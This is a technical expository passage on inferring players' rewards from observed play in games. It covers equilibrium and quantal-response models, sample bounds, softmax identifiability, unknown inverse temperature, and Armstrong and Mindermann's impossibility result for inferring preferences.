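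A simple procedure achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each player took each action, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and returns every pair of tables for which the frequencies form an equilibrium. These pairs are the solutions of a list of linear equations and inequalities.

To prove that this works, Barbara and colleagues take a table that is feasible under the true probabilities and adjust it to fit the estimated ones. Suppose South takes the bridge half the time overall but 40% of the time in the sample. Under the estimated probabilities, North's true losses average 0.4 on the bridge and 0.6 in the tunnel. Adding 0.2 to both bridge entries makes the routes equal again, and dividing the whole table by 1.4 keeps every entry between −1 and 1. No entry changes by more than 0.29. In general, once the observer has correctly identified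 which actions the players use, the Hausdorff distance is at most four times the larger of the two players' total frequency errors. For two actions, ordinary sampling theory then implies that about 8,000 rounds are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

If the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, so that one player's loss is the other's gain, a single table must satisfy both players' conditions. Correcting the table for one player can then break the other's indifference. Barbara and colleagues solve this problem by adjusting for one player's frequencies at a time, and they obtain the same rate.

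### Players within α of equilibrium

The assumption about π_min is hard to check, because an action that never appears in the record may be just below the threshold. The other remedy is to relax the assumption of perfect play. In an α-approximate equilibrium, the Nash gap is at most α, meaning that neither player could lower its average loss by more than α if the other kept its policy fixed.

This is a form of bounded rationality, but it is looser than quantal response because it limits only a player's average loss from mistakes. With α = 0.1, a firm may always take a route that is worse by 0.1, or take one that is worse by 2 on 5% of mornings.

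Return to the case in which South always takes the bridge, and let D = L(tunnel) − L(bridge), which is negative when the tunnel is better for North. If North never takes the bridge, the tunnel can be worse by at most α, so

−2 ≤ D ≤ α.

If North takes the bridge with probability π, then

−α/π ≤ D ≤ α/(1 − π),

again with D between −2 and 2. The lower limit holds because each trip over the bridge costs −D if the tunnel is better, and these trips may cost at most α on average. The upper limit does the same for trips through the tunnel.

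With α = 0.2 and π = 0.05, the lower limit is −4, which rules out nothing. The upper limit is 0.21, compared with 0.2 if North never takes the bridge. The two sets of feasible losses for North are now about 0.005 apart, compared with 1 under exact equilibrium. Because of the tolerance, it makes little difference whether the observer has noticed North's rare trips over the bridge.

The tolerance creates its own problem when an action's probability is near α/2. Suppose α = 0.1 and North takes the bridge on 5% of mornings. Even if the routes differ by the largest possible amount, 2, North loses only 0.1 on average, so the data put no limit on how bad the bridge is. If North takes the bridge on 6.5% of mornings, the difference can be at most 0.1/0.065, or 1.54. The table with 1 for the bridge and −1 for the tunnel is feasible in the 5% case, but in the 6.5% case it is 0.23 away from the nearest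 feasible table. An observer who wants an accuracy of 0.1 must therefore distinguish 5% from 6.5%.

In general, the observer has to detect a difference in frequency proportional to αε. After m rounds, the sampling error in the frequency of such a rare action is proportional to √(α/m). Setting the two equal gives m proportional to 1/(αε²). The full lower bound is of order

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

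and the counting procedure, now returning every pair of tables for which the observed frequencies are an α-approximate equilibrium, needs a number of rounds of order at most

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) + √n log(1/δ) / (εα).

The additional term accounts for actions the players use that have not yet appeared in the sample. When ε is smaller than about 1/√n, this term is negligible and the two bounds match.

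The upper bound was harder to prove than in the exact case because the repair here shrinks the whole table of losses. If a player could gain 0.11 under the estimated frequencies and α is 0.1, multiplying every loss by 0.1/0.11 brings the gain down to the limit. But this can move an entry by 0.09, nine times the 0.01 by which the gain exceeded the limit. A standard bound on the frequency errors would then give a sample requirement proportional to 1/α². Barbara and colleagues reduce it to 1/α by showing that a player within α of equilibrium can only rarely take actions with large losses, and that the sampling error for rare actions is small.

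The requirement still grows without limit as α approaches 0, which recovers the impossibility result for exact play. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 89 rounds at α = 0.1 and about 8,900 at α = 0.001. These bounds are more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning a study, since the proof guarantees that about 4 billion rounds are enough for two actions and α = 0.1.

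An observer who believes that play is exact can also use the tolerance. Barbara and colleagues suggest estimating the α-approximate set, since every table that makes the observed play an exact equilibrium also makes it an approximate one. The estimate will then contain a close approximation of the true losses, and the observer needs no assumption about π_min. But the approximate set is larger. With α = 0.2, it includes every table whose entries all lie within 0.2 of one another, whatever the players did. Limiting only how much players can lose through their errors makes the set easier to estimate but leaves more rewards in it, whereas softmax errors narrow down the reward.

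### Acting on an accurate set

Barbara and colleagues distinguish two uses of a feasible set. In work on auctions or pricing, an analyst may want every payoff that fits the behaviour, for example to find the range of outcomes that a new rule could produce. In inverse reinforcement learning, the usual next step is to train policies on a recovered reward and use them in the real environment. They caution that this step has no guarantee without further restrictions, citing the harmful new equilibria that Freihaut and Ramponi found.

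A small Hausdorff distance ensures that the estimated set contains a pair of reward tables close to the true pair. If every entry in the tables is within ε of its true value, any equilibrium of the game they define has a Nash gap of at most 2ε in the real game. However, the guarantee doesn't help an analyst identify that pair.

The two-van example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each firm takes each route half the time and the observer has estimated the feasible set perfectly, with a Hausdorff distance of 0. The set contains the true losses, under which the firms want to avoid each other. It also contains the reversed losses, under which each firm loses 1 when the vans take different routes and 0 when they take the same one, because 50-50 randomisation leaves both firms indifferent between the routes in that game too. A planner who picked the reversed losses could send both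 vans over the bridge every morning, believing neither firm would want to change. In the real game, each firm would lose 1 a day and could cut its loss to 0 if it alone switched to the tunnel.

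## A zero-sum game between players who make errors

Softmax errors narrow down the reward because costly errors are rarer than cheap ones, so the frequency of an error indicates its cost.

The softmax rule gives each action b a probability of exp(η r̄₂(b)) divided by a sum that is the same for every action. The sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, and taking logs leaves

log(ν(b₁) / ν(b₂)) = η × (r̄₂(b₁) − r̄₂(b₂)).

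In the café example, the bakery sold coffee every day, so this equation gave the café's gain from baking once η was known. When an opponent mixes its actions, each average in the equation weights the player's rewards by how often the opponent plays each action, and many different rewards have the same average.

### One average, many goalkeepers

Suppose a penalty kicker shoots left and right equally often, and the goalkeeper dives left on 73% of kicks, where left and right are from the kicker's point of view. Suppose also that η = 1. Since log(0.73/0.27) is about 1, diving left earns the keeper about 1 more on average than diving right.

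The keeper gains g₁ by diving left instead of right when the ball goes left, and g₂ by doing so when the ball goes right. The observer knows only that g₁ and g₂ average 1. Three pairs with this average lead to very different predictions about how often the keeper dives left.

| g₁, g₂ | Kicker shoots left half the time | Kicker always shoots left | Kicker always shoots right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
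| 2, 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5, −3 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The first keeper prefers diving left and doesn't care where the ball goes, while the third cares a lot about guessing correctly. Watching more penalties against the same kicker won't distinguish them, because all three keepers dive left 73% of the time. The difference matters to a kicker considering always shooting right, and Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of such data can protect a player in this position from a loss.

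### Two players, one table

In a zero-sum game the kicker's reward is the keeper's loss, so a single table describes both players and the kicker's choices are evidence about it too. The kicker shoots left and right equally often, so the two shots must earn the same on average against this keeper. Unfortunately, this doesn't rule out any of the three pairs. Here is a table of the kicker's rewards in which the keeper's gains are 1 and 1:

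| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0 | 1 |
| Kicker shoots right | 0 | 1 |

And here is one in which they are 5 and −3:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.85 | 5.85 |
| Kicker shoots right | 3 | 0 |

In the second table, either shot earns the kicker about 2.2 against a keeper who dives left 73% of the time. The two games therefore have the same quantal response equilibrium, which is the observed play.

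There are too few equations to determine the payoff table. A player with m actions gives m − 1 equations, one for each comparison with a baseline action, and an opponent with n actions gives n − 1. That makes m + n − 2 equations for m × n unknown payoffs. The penalty game has 2 equations for 4 unknowns, and a game with ten actions per player has 18 equations for 100.

One of the missing numbers doesn't matter, because adding a constant to the whole table changes neither player's choices. The other (m − 1)(n − 1) describe how the advantage of one action over another depends on what the opponent does. Any table is the sum of a constant, a part that depends only on the first player's action, a part that depends only on the second player's action, and an interaction that averages to zero against either player's observed policy. The equations determine the two parts that depend on a single player's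 action exactly, but they don't restrict the interaction at all. A player needs to know the interaction to predict how an opponent will react to a change of policy.

### Rewards built from features

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, which Liao, Zhu and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, closes the gap by reducing the number of unknowns. It assumes that the reward is linear,

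Q(a, b) = φ₁(a, b) θ₁ + … + φ_d(a, b) θ_d,

where Q is the first player's reward, the φ's are features that the observer knows and the θ's are d unknown weights. Each log ratio then gives a linear equation in the weights. Stacking the equations from both players gives a system X θ = y, in which X has m + n − 2 rows and d columns. The entries of X are differences in average features, and the entries of y are log ratios divided by η, with the sign reversed for the second player.

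Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if and only if X has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. If the rank is d, X sends only the zero vector to zero, so two solutions can't differ. If the rank is lower, X also sends some nonzero vector ξ to zero, and adding ξ to any solution produces another.

Suppose, for example, that a shot earns the kicker nothing if the keeper dives the correct way. If the keeper dives the wrong way, it earns θ₁ on the left and θ₂ on the right. The keeper's play gives the first equation below and the kicker's gives the second:

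0.5 θ₁ − 0.5 θ₂ = 1

0.27 θ₁ − 0.73 θ₂ = 0

The solution is about θ₁ = 3.2 and θ₂ = 1.2. With these values, the observer can predict that if the kicker always shoots right, the keeper will dive left 24% of the time.

But the prediction depends on the features. Another observer might assume that the keeper loses θ₁ by diving the wrong way on either side, and loses a further θ₂ by diving to a weaker right side. This system also has rank 2, and its solution is θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. It reproduces the observed play just as well, but predicts that the keeper will dive left 73% of the time wherever the kicker shoots. With two equations and two weights, we can't tell from the data which observer chose the wrong features. We could in a game with many more equations than weights, because usually no weights would satisfy all the equations if the features were wrong.

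Having enough equations doesn't guarantee the rank condition either. If the keeper also dived each way half the time, both equations in the first model would reduce to θ₁ = θ₂, and the observed play would fit a successful shot being worth 1 or 100 equally well.

### Estimating the weights

An observer with a limited record of play has to estimate the policies first. Liao and colleagues count how often each player took each action, put these frequencies into the equations, and choose the weights that minimise the sum of the equations' squared errors.

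Suppose a record of 250 penalties shows 130 shots to the left (52%, when the true rate is 50%) and 175 dives to the left (70%, when the true rate is 73%). Errors of this size are common in such a sample. In the first model, the estimated weights are then 2.5 and 1.0 instead of 3.2 and 1.2. The predicted share of left dives against a kicker who always shoots right changes less, from 24% to 28%.

If the rank condition holds and the observer sees N rounds, the sum of squared errors over the whole reward table is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order at most

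(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N.

The typical error therefore halves when the record is four times as long. The formula omits constants that grow as η or the probability of the rarest action shrinks.

If the rank condition fails, solving the estimated equations can give absurd answers, because sampling noise usually makes dependent equations look independent. Suppose both players choose each side half the time, but the observed frequencies are 52% left for the kicker and 49% left for the keeper. The equations then have a single solution, about θ₁ = −5.8 and θ₂ = −6.2, so the kicker appears to strongly dislike sending the keeper the wrong way.

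Liao and colleagues avoid this by reporting the set of all weight vectors whose length is within a limit chosen in advance and whose sum of squared errors in the equations is below a threshold. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it must allow for enough sampling noise that the set contains all the truly feasible weights with high probability. Without the limit on length, the feasible set would be unbounded in every direction that the equations leave open. The Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

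Anyone who needs a single reward must choose one from the set. Liao and colleagues suggest the shortest weight vector as a natural choice, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly selects one least-squares reward for a single agent. Choosing this way makes the estimate stable, but it is not neutral in a game. If the penalty game has one weight for each of its four cells, the shortest vector that fits is −0.5 in both cells where the keeper dives left and 0.5 in both where the keeper dives right. These weights describe a keeper who doesn't care where the ball goes, so the rule has set the interaction to zero without any evidence that it is zero.

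### Games with many steps

In a Markov game a player also has to consider where an action leads. Liao and colleagues study zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps, in which Q(s, a, b) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. At each step, softmax players choose according to Q just as they choose according to the reward in a one-step game, so the same equations determine it. The observer then estimates how the state changes and subtracts the expected value of the next state:

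r(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

V includes the entropy bonuses as well as the rewards. The procedure works backwards from the last step because V at each step depends on Q at that step. The observer can therefore determine the reward at a step only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one.

All states share the same weights, so each additional state adds equations without adding unknowns. With S states, there are S(m + n − 2) equations for the d weights at each step. If every cell in every state had its own weight, the unknowns would grow as fast as the equations, and extra states wouldn't help.

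The basic method requires players to visit every state with some minimum probability at every step. To relax this requirement, Liao and colleagues also analyse a version in which the policies themselves depend on a small number of features. The observer fits these policies by maximum likelihood, which pools evidence across states, and accepts larger errors in states the players seldom reach. In both versions, the error in the reward set shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of games observed.

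### What the simulations found

Liao and colleagues tested the one-step method on two simulated games with η = 0.5, using between 1,000 and a million rounds and repeating each test 100 times. In the first game, one player had four actions, the other had six, and the reward had two weights. The rank condition held, and the errors in the weights and in the reward table fell at close to the predicted rate as the number of rounds grew.

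In the second, each player had six actions and the reward had six weights. The rank of the ten equations was too low to determine the weights, since at least five of the equations were combinations of the others. The estimated weights did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium of the estimated game still converged to the observed play.

They present this convergence as evidence that the estimate is a valid explanation of the players' behaviour. That is true, but the test is easy to pass. A zero-sum game has only one quantal response equilibrium, so every feasible reward, including those of all three goalkeepers, reproduces the observed play exactly by definition.

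The simulated Markov game had four states, six steps and five actions per player. In the results below, the reward error is the square root of the summed squared errors in the reward table. The behaviour error measures how far the estimated equilibrium policies are from the true ones, with a maximum of 1 for each player.

| Sample size | Reward error | Behaviour error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
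| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

An error that shrinks as 1/√N should fall by a factor of 3.2 when the sample grows tenfold. The behaviour error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7. The last doubling of the sample cut the reward error by 8%, compared with the 29% expected at that rate. Liao and colleagues conclude that their method is statistically consistent, meaning that its estimates would converge to the true values with unlimited data. The behaviour results fit that conclusion, but the reward error may be levelling off well above zero.

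### Players with separate rewards

Most games are not zero-sum. If the kicker and the keeper have separate reward tables, the kicker's choices reveal nothing about the keeper's table and each player's own choices must do all the work. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that one quantal response equilibrium then reveals only a player's average reward for each action, taken over the opponent's observed policy. In a one-step game, their description of the first player's feasible rewards becomes

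r(a, b) = [ log μ(a)/η + V − Σ ν(b′) r(a, b′) ] / ν(b),

where V is a constant and the sum runs over every opponent action b′ except b. The analyst can choose the rewards against all but one of the opponent's actions freely, and the formula supplies the rest. In the penalty game, choosing g₁ = 5 forces g₂ to be (1 − 0.5 × 5)/0.5 = −3.

Dividing by ν(b) magnifies errors when the opponent rarely plays b. Suppose the kicker shoots right on only 5% of kicks and the keeper's average gain from diving left is still 1. Then g₂ is 1 if g₁ is 1, but −0.9 if g₁ is 1.1. In a February 2025 draft, Freihaut and Ramponi give a sample requirement for these games that grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action, so halving Δ multiplies the requirement by 16.

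The draft also has an example in which the averages are enough. Two stag hunters have the same rewards but different inverse temperatures, 0.5 and 1. (The draft calls these regularisation parameters, but its frequencies fit only if they are inverse temperatures.) The noisier hunter hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Let s be a hunter's gain from choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and h the gain from choosing hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. Then

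0.89 s − 0.11 h = log(0.78/0.22) / 0.5

0.78 s − 0.22 h = log(0.89/0.11) / 1

and the solution is close to the true values of s = 3 and h = 1. This works because each hunter faces a partner who mixes differently, so the observer sees two different averages of the same two gains. If the hunters were equally noisy and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that another restriction, separability, determines the reward in a zero-sum game up to a constant. A reward is separable if it is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. This is a drastic assumption in a one-step game because it sets the interaction to zero. The keeper's gain from diving left would have to be the same wherever the ball went. Separable rewards are more plausible in Markov games, where the players can still affect each other through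 the state.

### One equilibrium or several

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to softmax players mainly because they take such players' games to have a unique equilibrium, which would leave no doubt about which one the players, or a planner using the recovered reward, will choose. This is true of zero-sum games but not of games in general. In Ada and Ben's stag hunt, a hunter who chooses stag over hare gains 1 (4 instead of 3) if the partner hunts stag and loses 2 (0 instead of 2) if the partner hunts hare. With η = 1, the game has a single equilibrium, where each hunts stag about 20% of the time. With η = 5, it has three, with stag probabilities of 0.99, 0.73 and almost 0, so a planner who recovered these rewards exactly would still not know which equilibrium to expect.

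*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium with any number of players. If C is the large matrix containing all the players' cost tables, C + Cᵀ must be positive semidefinite, which means that xᵀ(C + Cᵀ)x ≥ 0 for every vector x. The paper's model also lets a player's cost depend directly on its own mix of actions. An ordinary two-player table has no such dependence, and there the condition essentially requires the game to be zero-sum, apart from costs that each player attaches to its own actions. The condition is therefore little help with games like the stag hunt, although the equilibrium can still be unique when the condition fails, as it is for hunters with η = 1.

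Yu and colleagues want to design costs, such as tolls and subsidies, that lead players to avoid collisions or share resources fairly. They note that different costs can produce the same equilibrium. This doesn't hinder a designer, who can impose any costs that work, but an observer has to find the costs the players already have.

### What the equations require

Solving the equations for the gaps also requires knowing η. The choice frequencies determine only η times the gap, so an observer who assumes twice the true η will recover gaps half their true size. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates η and the gaps together, but has to fix the length of the weight vector in advance.

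Even with η known, the observer needs to see every action often enough to estimate its log ratio. If an action never appears, its estimated log ratio is infinite. For a player with two actions, the estimated gap has a standard error of about

1 / (η √(N p(1 − p))),

where p is the probability of the better action. Relative to the size of the gap, this is smallest when the player chooses the better action about 92% of the time. With 1,000 observations, the standard error is then about 5% of the gap. It is 32% of the gap if the player chooses the better action 55% of the time.

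Very sharp players can be hard to learn from. Bergerault and colleagues point out that the error bound for the least-squares method grows with the inverse of the smallest action probability, and that this inverse is of order |B| exp(2ηS) in the worst case, where |B| is the number of actions and S limits the length of the weight vector. With two actions and S = 1, |B| exp(2ηS) is about 15 at η = 1 and 44,000 at η = 5.

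## A player whose degree or kind of rationality is unknown

A café that bakes on 88% of days may gain 1 from baking and have an inverse temperature of 2, or gain 2 and have an inverse temperature of 1. Softmax choice probabilities depend only on the product of the two numbers, which is 2 in both cases, so we can't tell from any record of its choices whether the café is careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake.

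Often this doesn't matter. Suppose the bakery has learned the product of η and the gap for days with coffee and for days without. Doubling both gaps and halving η leaves every prediction unchanged, so the bakery can assume any positive η when it chooses its policy, as long as the café's real η stays the same.

If the café hires a more careful manager with an η of 4, the two explanations predict different behavior. A café that gains 1 from baking will now skip about one day in 56, and one that gains 2 will skip about one in 3,000. An unknown η also prevents comparisons between players. If two cafés each bake on 88% of days and the town has one baking permit to give, their records don't show which café would lose more without it.

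An observer can determine the scale of the reward by seeing how play responds when the reward changes by a known amount. Suppose the town charges the café 1 unit of reward for each day it bakes. A café with a gain of 1 and an η of 2 will then bake on 50% of days, while one with a gain of 2 and an η of 1 will bake on 73%. The drop in the log of the odds of baking, divided by the charge, equals η. This works only if the observer knows how much the charge lowers the café's reward.

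### Estimating reward and rationality together

Without such a change, the observer has to fix the scale by assumption. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* does this for zero-sum games with linear rewards by assuming that the observer knows the length of the weight vector θ. The earlier equations, X θ = y, divided the log ratios by a known η. With the undivided log ratios in a list ℓ, they become

X (ηθ) = ℓ.

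Least squares gives an estimate w of the product ηθ. If θ has length C, then η is the length of w divided by C, and θ is w divided by η.

In the first model of the penalty game, w is about (3.2, 1.2), which has length 3.4. An observer who sets C to 3.4 concludes that η is 1, while one who sets C to 1 concludes that η is 3.4 and the weights are 0.94 and 0.35. Both find that scoring on the left is worth 2.7 times as much as scoring on the right.

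The solution is unique if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player favours some action over another. If both players choose evenly among all their actions, w is zero, and no reward of length C would produce that play. With m and n actions and N observed rounds, the errors in θ and in 1/η are both of order at most

√((m + n) log(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The omitted constants grow as the rarest action becomes rarer and as the equations come closer to repeating one another. If the rank condition fails, the method can return a set of reward and temperature pairs, but it then needs an upper limit on how random the players could be.

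The main experiment used random games with ten actions per player and five weights. The true η was 0.5 and the true weight vector had length 1. With 10,000 rounds per game, the average errors over 50 trials were as follows.

| What the observer assumed | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Correct length, η estimated | 0.12 |
| η = 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| η = 1 | 0.50 |
| η = 0.25 | 1.04 |

The two large errors arise almost entirely because the recovered vector has half its true length in one case and twice its true length in the other, however much data the observer has. The paper accurately presents the first row as success without prior knowledge of the temperature, but the method was given the true length, which fixes the scale just as completely as the temperature would.

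Another test varied the assumed length of the weight vector from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The direction of the weights stayed accurate because least squares determines it before the length enters the calculation. This is the more useful result for an observer who wants to know which features matter most but cannot know the length. Assuming that the length is known is harder to defend in Markov games, because it must be the length of the weights for immediate reward and future value combined.

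The method also assumes that both players have the same η. If they don't, each player's equations have a different scale, and solving them together can get even the direction of the recovered reward wrong. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed a separate η for each player because a single value did not fit their experiments.

Players in the same role can also differ in how responsive they are to rewards. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer study one model in which players know how responsiveness varies across the population and another in which they systematically underestimate how responsive others are. The variation matters to an observer even when players have no mistaken beliefs. Suppose half of a town's cafés have an η of 10, the other half choose at random, and each gains 1 by baking.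 Together they bake on 75% of days, as would a single café with an η of 1.1. If the gain doubles, the single-café model predicts 90%, but the real share stays at 75%.

### When the errors can take any form

So far the observer has known that the errors are softmax. Without such a restriction, quantal response equilibrium can fit any play, as in the earlier example of a player who chooses the worse action nine times in ten. The shocks in that example had different distributions, but Haile and colleagues proved that the problem remains even with identical distributions if the shocks can be correlated.

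Goeree and colleagues give a simple construction for the correlated case. The two actions are again worth 1 and 2. The better action's shock is drawn evenly from 0 to 20. The worse action's shock is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the total exceeds 20. Both shocks are then spread evenly from 0 to 20, and subtracting 10 from each gives them an average of zero. With the shocks added, the worse action is ahead by 1 unless its shock was reduced by 20, so the player again chooses it nine times in ten.

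If any reward table is compatible with any play, the play in a single game contains no information about the rewards. Haile and colleagues point out that the observer can't even narrow the range of possible rewards, let alone identify the exact one.

An observer who assumes softmax avoids the problem but cannot check the assumption. If the reward table is known, the logit equilibria trace out a curve as η varies, and play far from the curve counts against the model. But an observer who doesn't know the table can match any frequencies by setting each gap in average reward to 1/η times the log ratio of the two actions' frequencies. Haile and colleagues cite Steven Berry's more general result that, for any given distribution of shocks, some set of average rewards reproduces the observed choice probabilities. A perfect fit in one game is therefore no evidence that the errors were softmax, unless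 features or other restrictions leave fewer unknowns than equations.

Goeree and colleagues reply by restricting the responses instead of the shocks. In a regular quantal response, every action has positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with the average rewards. An action becomes more likely when its own average reward rises and the others stay the same. Actions with higher average rewards are also always more likely than actions with lower ones, a condition called monotonicity, which rules out the constructions above.

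These conditions restrict play substantially when the rewards are known. In one version of matching pennies, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins on Up–Left and Down–Right, and Column wins otherwise. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, except that Row gets 9 for Up–Left. Up is better for Row if Column plays Left more than a sixth of the time, and Left is better for Column if Row plays Up less than half the time. Monotonicity then requires Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between a sixth and half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies fall within these limits. The regular model also predicts that Row will play Up more often as the prize for Up–Left grows, and laboratory subjects do. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's frequency doesn't change.

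Monotonicity allows only a ranking of actions to be inferred from how often the player chooses them. The café that bakes on 88% of days must earn more on average from baking than from not baking, but the gain could be of any size. Even the ranking depends on the errors being similar across actions. Goeree and colleagues consider three actions worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal shocks whose variance is 10 for the first and 0.01 for the others. The player chooses the first about 26% of the time and the second almost never. (They say the first is chosen about half the time, but that would require a much larger variance.) An action whose reward varies a lot from one occasion to the next can therefore look better than it is.

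### Comparing behaviour across games

Haile and colleagues find it more promising to observe the same players in different games. The key assumption is that the distribution of the shocks stays the same when the rewards change. Under this assumption, if one action's average reward rises while the others stay the same, players must choose that action at least as often as before. If several average rewards change and the actions are ranked from largest gain to smallest, the combined probability of the top-ranked actions must not fall, however many of them are counted.

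For an observer inferring rewards, a fixed distribution of shocks serves the same purpose as the fixed η in the baking-charge example. But the laboratory evidence that Haile and colleagues collect is mixed. A single distribution explained how behaviour changed across versions of the traveler's dilemma. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution in auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed. In other studies, the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience.

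Changes in the size of the stakes are a particular problem for softmax. Multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect as multiplying η by 100, so errors should nearly vanish. But Goeree and colleagues report an experiment by Laury and Holt in which people's choices varied just as much when the payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A power rule fitted better. It makes each action's probability proportional to its average reward raised to a fixed power, so only the ratios of the rewards matter.

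The choice between the two rules changes what the observer recovers. If a café bakes on 88% of days, softmax with an η of 2 implies that it earns 1 more from baking than from not baking, while a power rule with an exponent of 2 implies that it earns 2.7 times as much. Both are true if the café earns 2.7 from baking and 1 from not baking. If the town then pays it 5 a day whether or not it bakes, softmax predicts that it will still bake on 88% of days, but the power rule predicts only 62%. Adding a constant to a player's rewards doesn't change the player's behavior under softmax, but whether it changes a real player's behavior depends on the form of that player's errors.

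A model can also fit poorly because the reward is wrong, not the error model. In another matching pennies experiment, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected quantal response with independent and identically distributed shocks, but could fit the data by allowing for risk aversion. The observer has to decide whether to change the reward or the error model, and the data from that game may support either change.

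### Separating goals from the way players pursue them

The record of a café's choices doesn't even rule out a negative inverse temperature. A café with an η of −2 that loses 1 by baking also bakes on 88% of days, because the product is still 2. This café usually does the opposite of what it prefers, which nobody would believe of a real café.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to divide it into a planner and a reward. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because one can define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

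Observed behaviour can be divided into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how they choose actions given that reward. The three simplest divisions give very different explanations of the same behaviour. In the first, the person wants nothing and just follows the observed policy. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to take the actions they take. In the third, the person wants the opposite of what they want in the second, and always chooses the worst available action. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help in general, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment.

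Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a machine follows on a person's behalf, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the machine must choose between two options whose rewards can each be anywhere from −1 to 1. If it picks one, its regret could be as high as 2, and if it tosses a coin, its average regret could still be as high as 1.

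Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that fit must together generate the policy, so their program can't be much shorter than the program for the policy alone. The three simple divisions add only a few lines to the policy's program, so they are close to this minimum. They argue that a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is longer, and that reversing both its planner and its reward adds almost nothing to its length. A preference for simplicity therefore favours these absurd divisions over the realistic account, and doesn't distinguish the realistic account from its opposite. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could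 make any chosen explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The result rules out inference without assumptions, but fairly modest assumptions can remove the most extreme alternatives. If the town charges the café 1 for baking, the café with an η of 2 bakes less, while the one with an η of −2 bakes on 98% of days. An observer who assumes that the café dislikes paying can therefore reject the negative η. That assumption is about the café's reward and doesn't come from its behaviour, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point. They call such assumptions normative and suggest that people already share many of them, since people often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

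Ordinary biases are harder to handle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that systematic mistakes mislead an observer who expects only random ones. For example, if someone plans only a day ahead, an observer who assumes softmax choice will take the resulting choices as evidence of what that person wants. Researchers can model such biases and estimate them alongside the reward, or learn the planner from examples where they already know the reward. Both approaches work only if the assumed biases, or the examples, match the people whose rewards are being inferred.

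### How wrong the model of errors can be

Since every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, it helps to know which mistakes an inference can survive. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for a single decision-maker. Suppose the observer assumes that a reward R leads to the policy f(R), but it really leads to g(R). With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R̂ for which

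f(R̂) = g(R).

The assumed model f is robust to the real behaviour g if R̂ is always equivalent to R and the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under f. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires R̂ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to order all policies the same way.

Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes: multiplying the reward by a positive number, shifting reward between states in the way that never affects choice, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same. The last two don't change a softmax policy, and the first has the same effect as changing η. By the stricter standard, softmax is therefore robust to a wrong η but to no other mistake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification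 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this, including when η depends on the reward.

Under the looser standard, the player's errors can take any form as long as every action has positive probability and the optimal actions in each state are the most likely ones. In a one-step problem, every regular quantal response meets this condition. An observer who wrongly assumes softmax will misjudge how much better one action is than another, but will still find the best action.

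That reassurance doesn't carry over to games, where the best response to a mixed policy depends on the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose the café gains 1 from baking when the bakery always sells coffee and loses 1 when the bakery never does. The café's η is 2 in the first case but 0.5 in the second, perhaps because it is less attentive when the bakery isn't competing. An observer who assumes an η of 2 throughout will estimate the gain correctly but put the loss at 0.25. Both signs are right, but the observer will expect the café to favour baking whenever the bakery sells coffee on more than 20% of days, although the real threshold is 50%.

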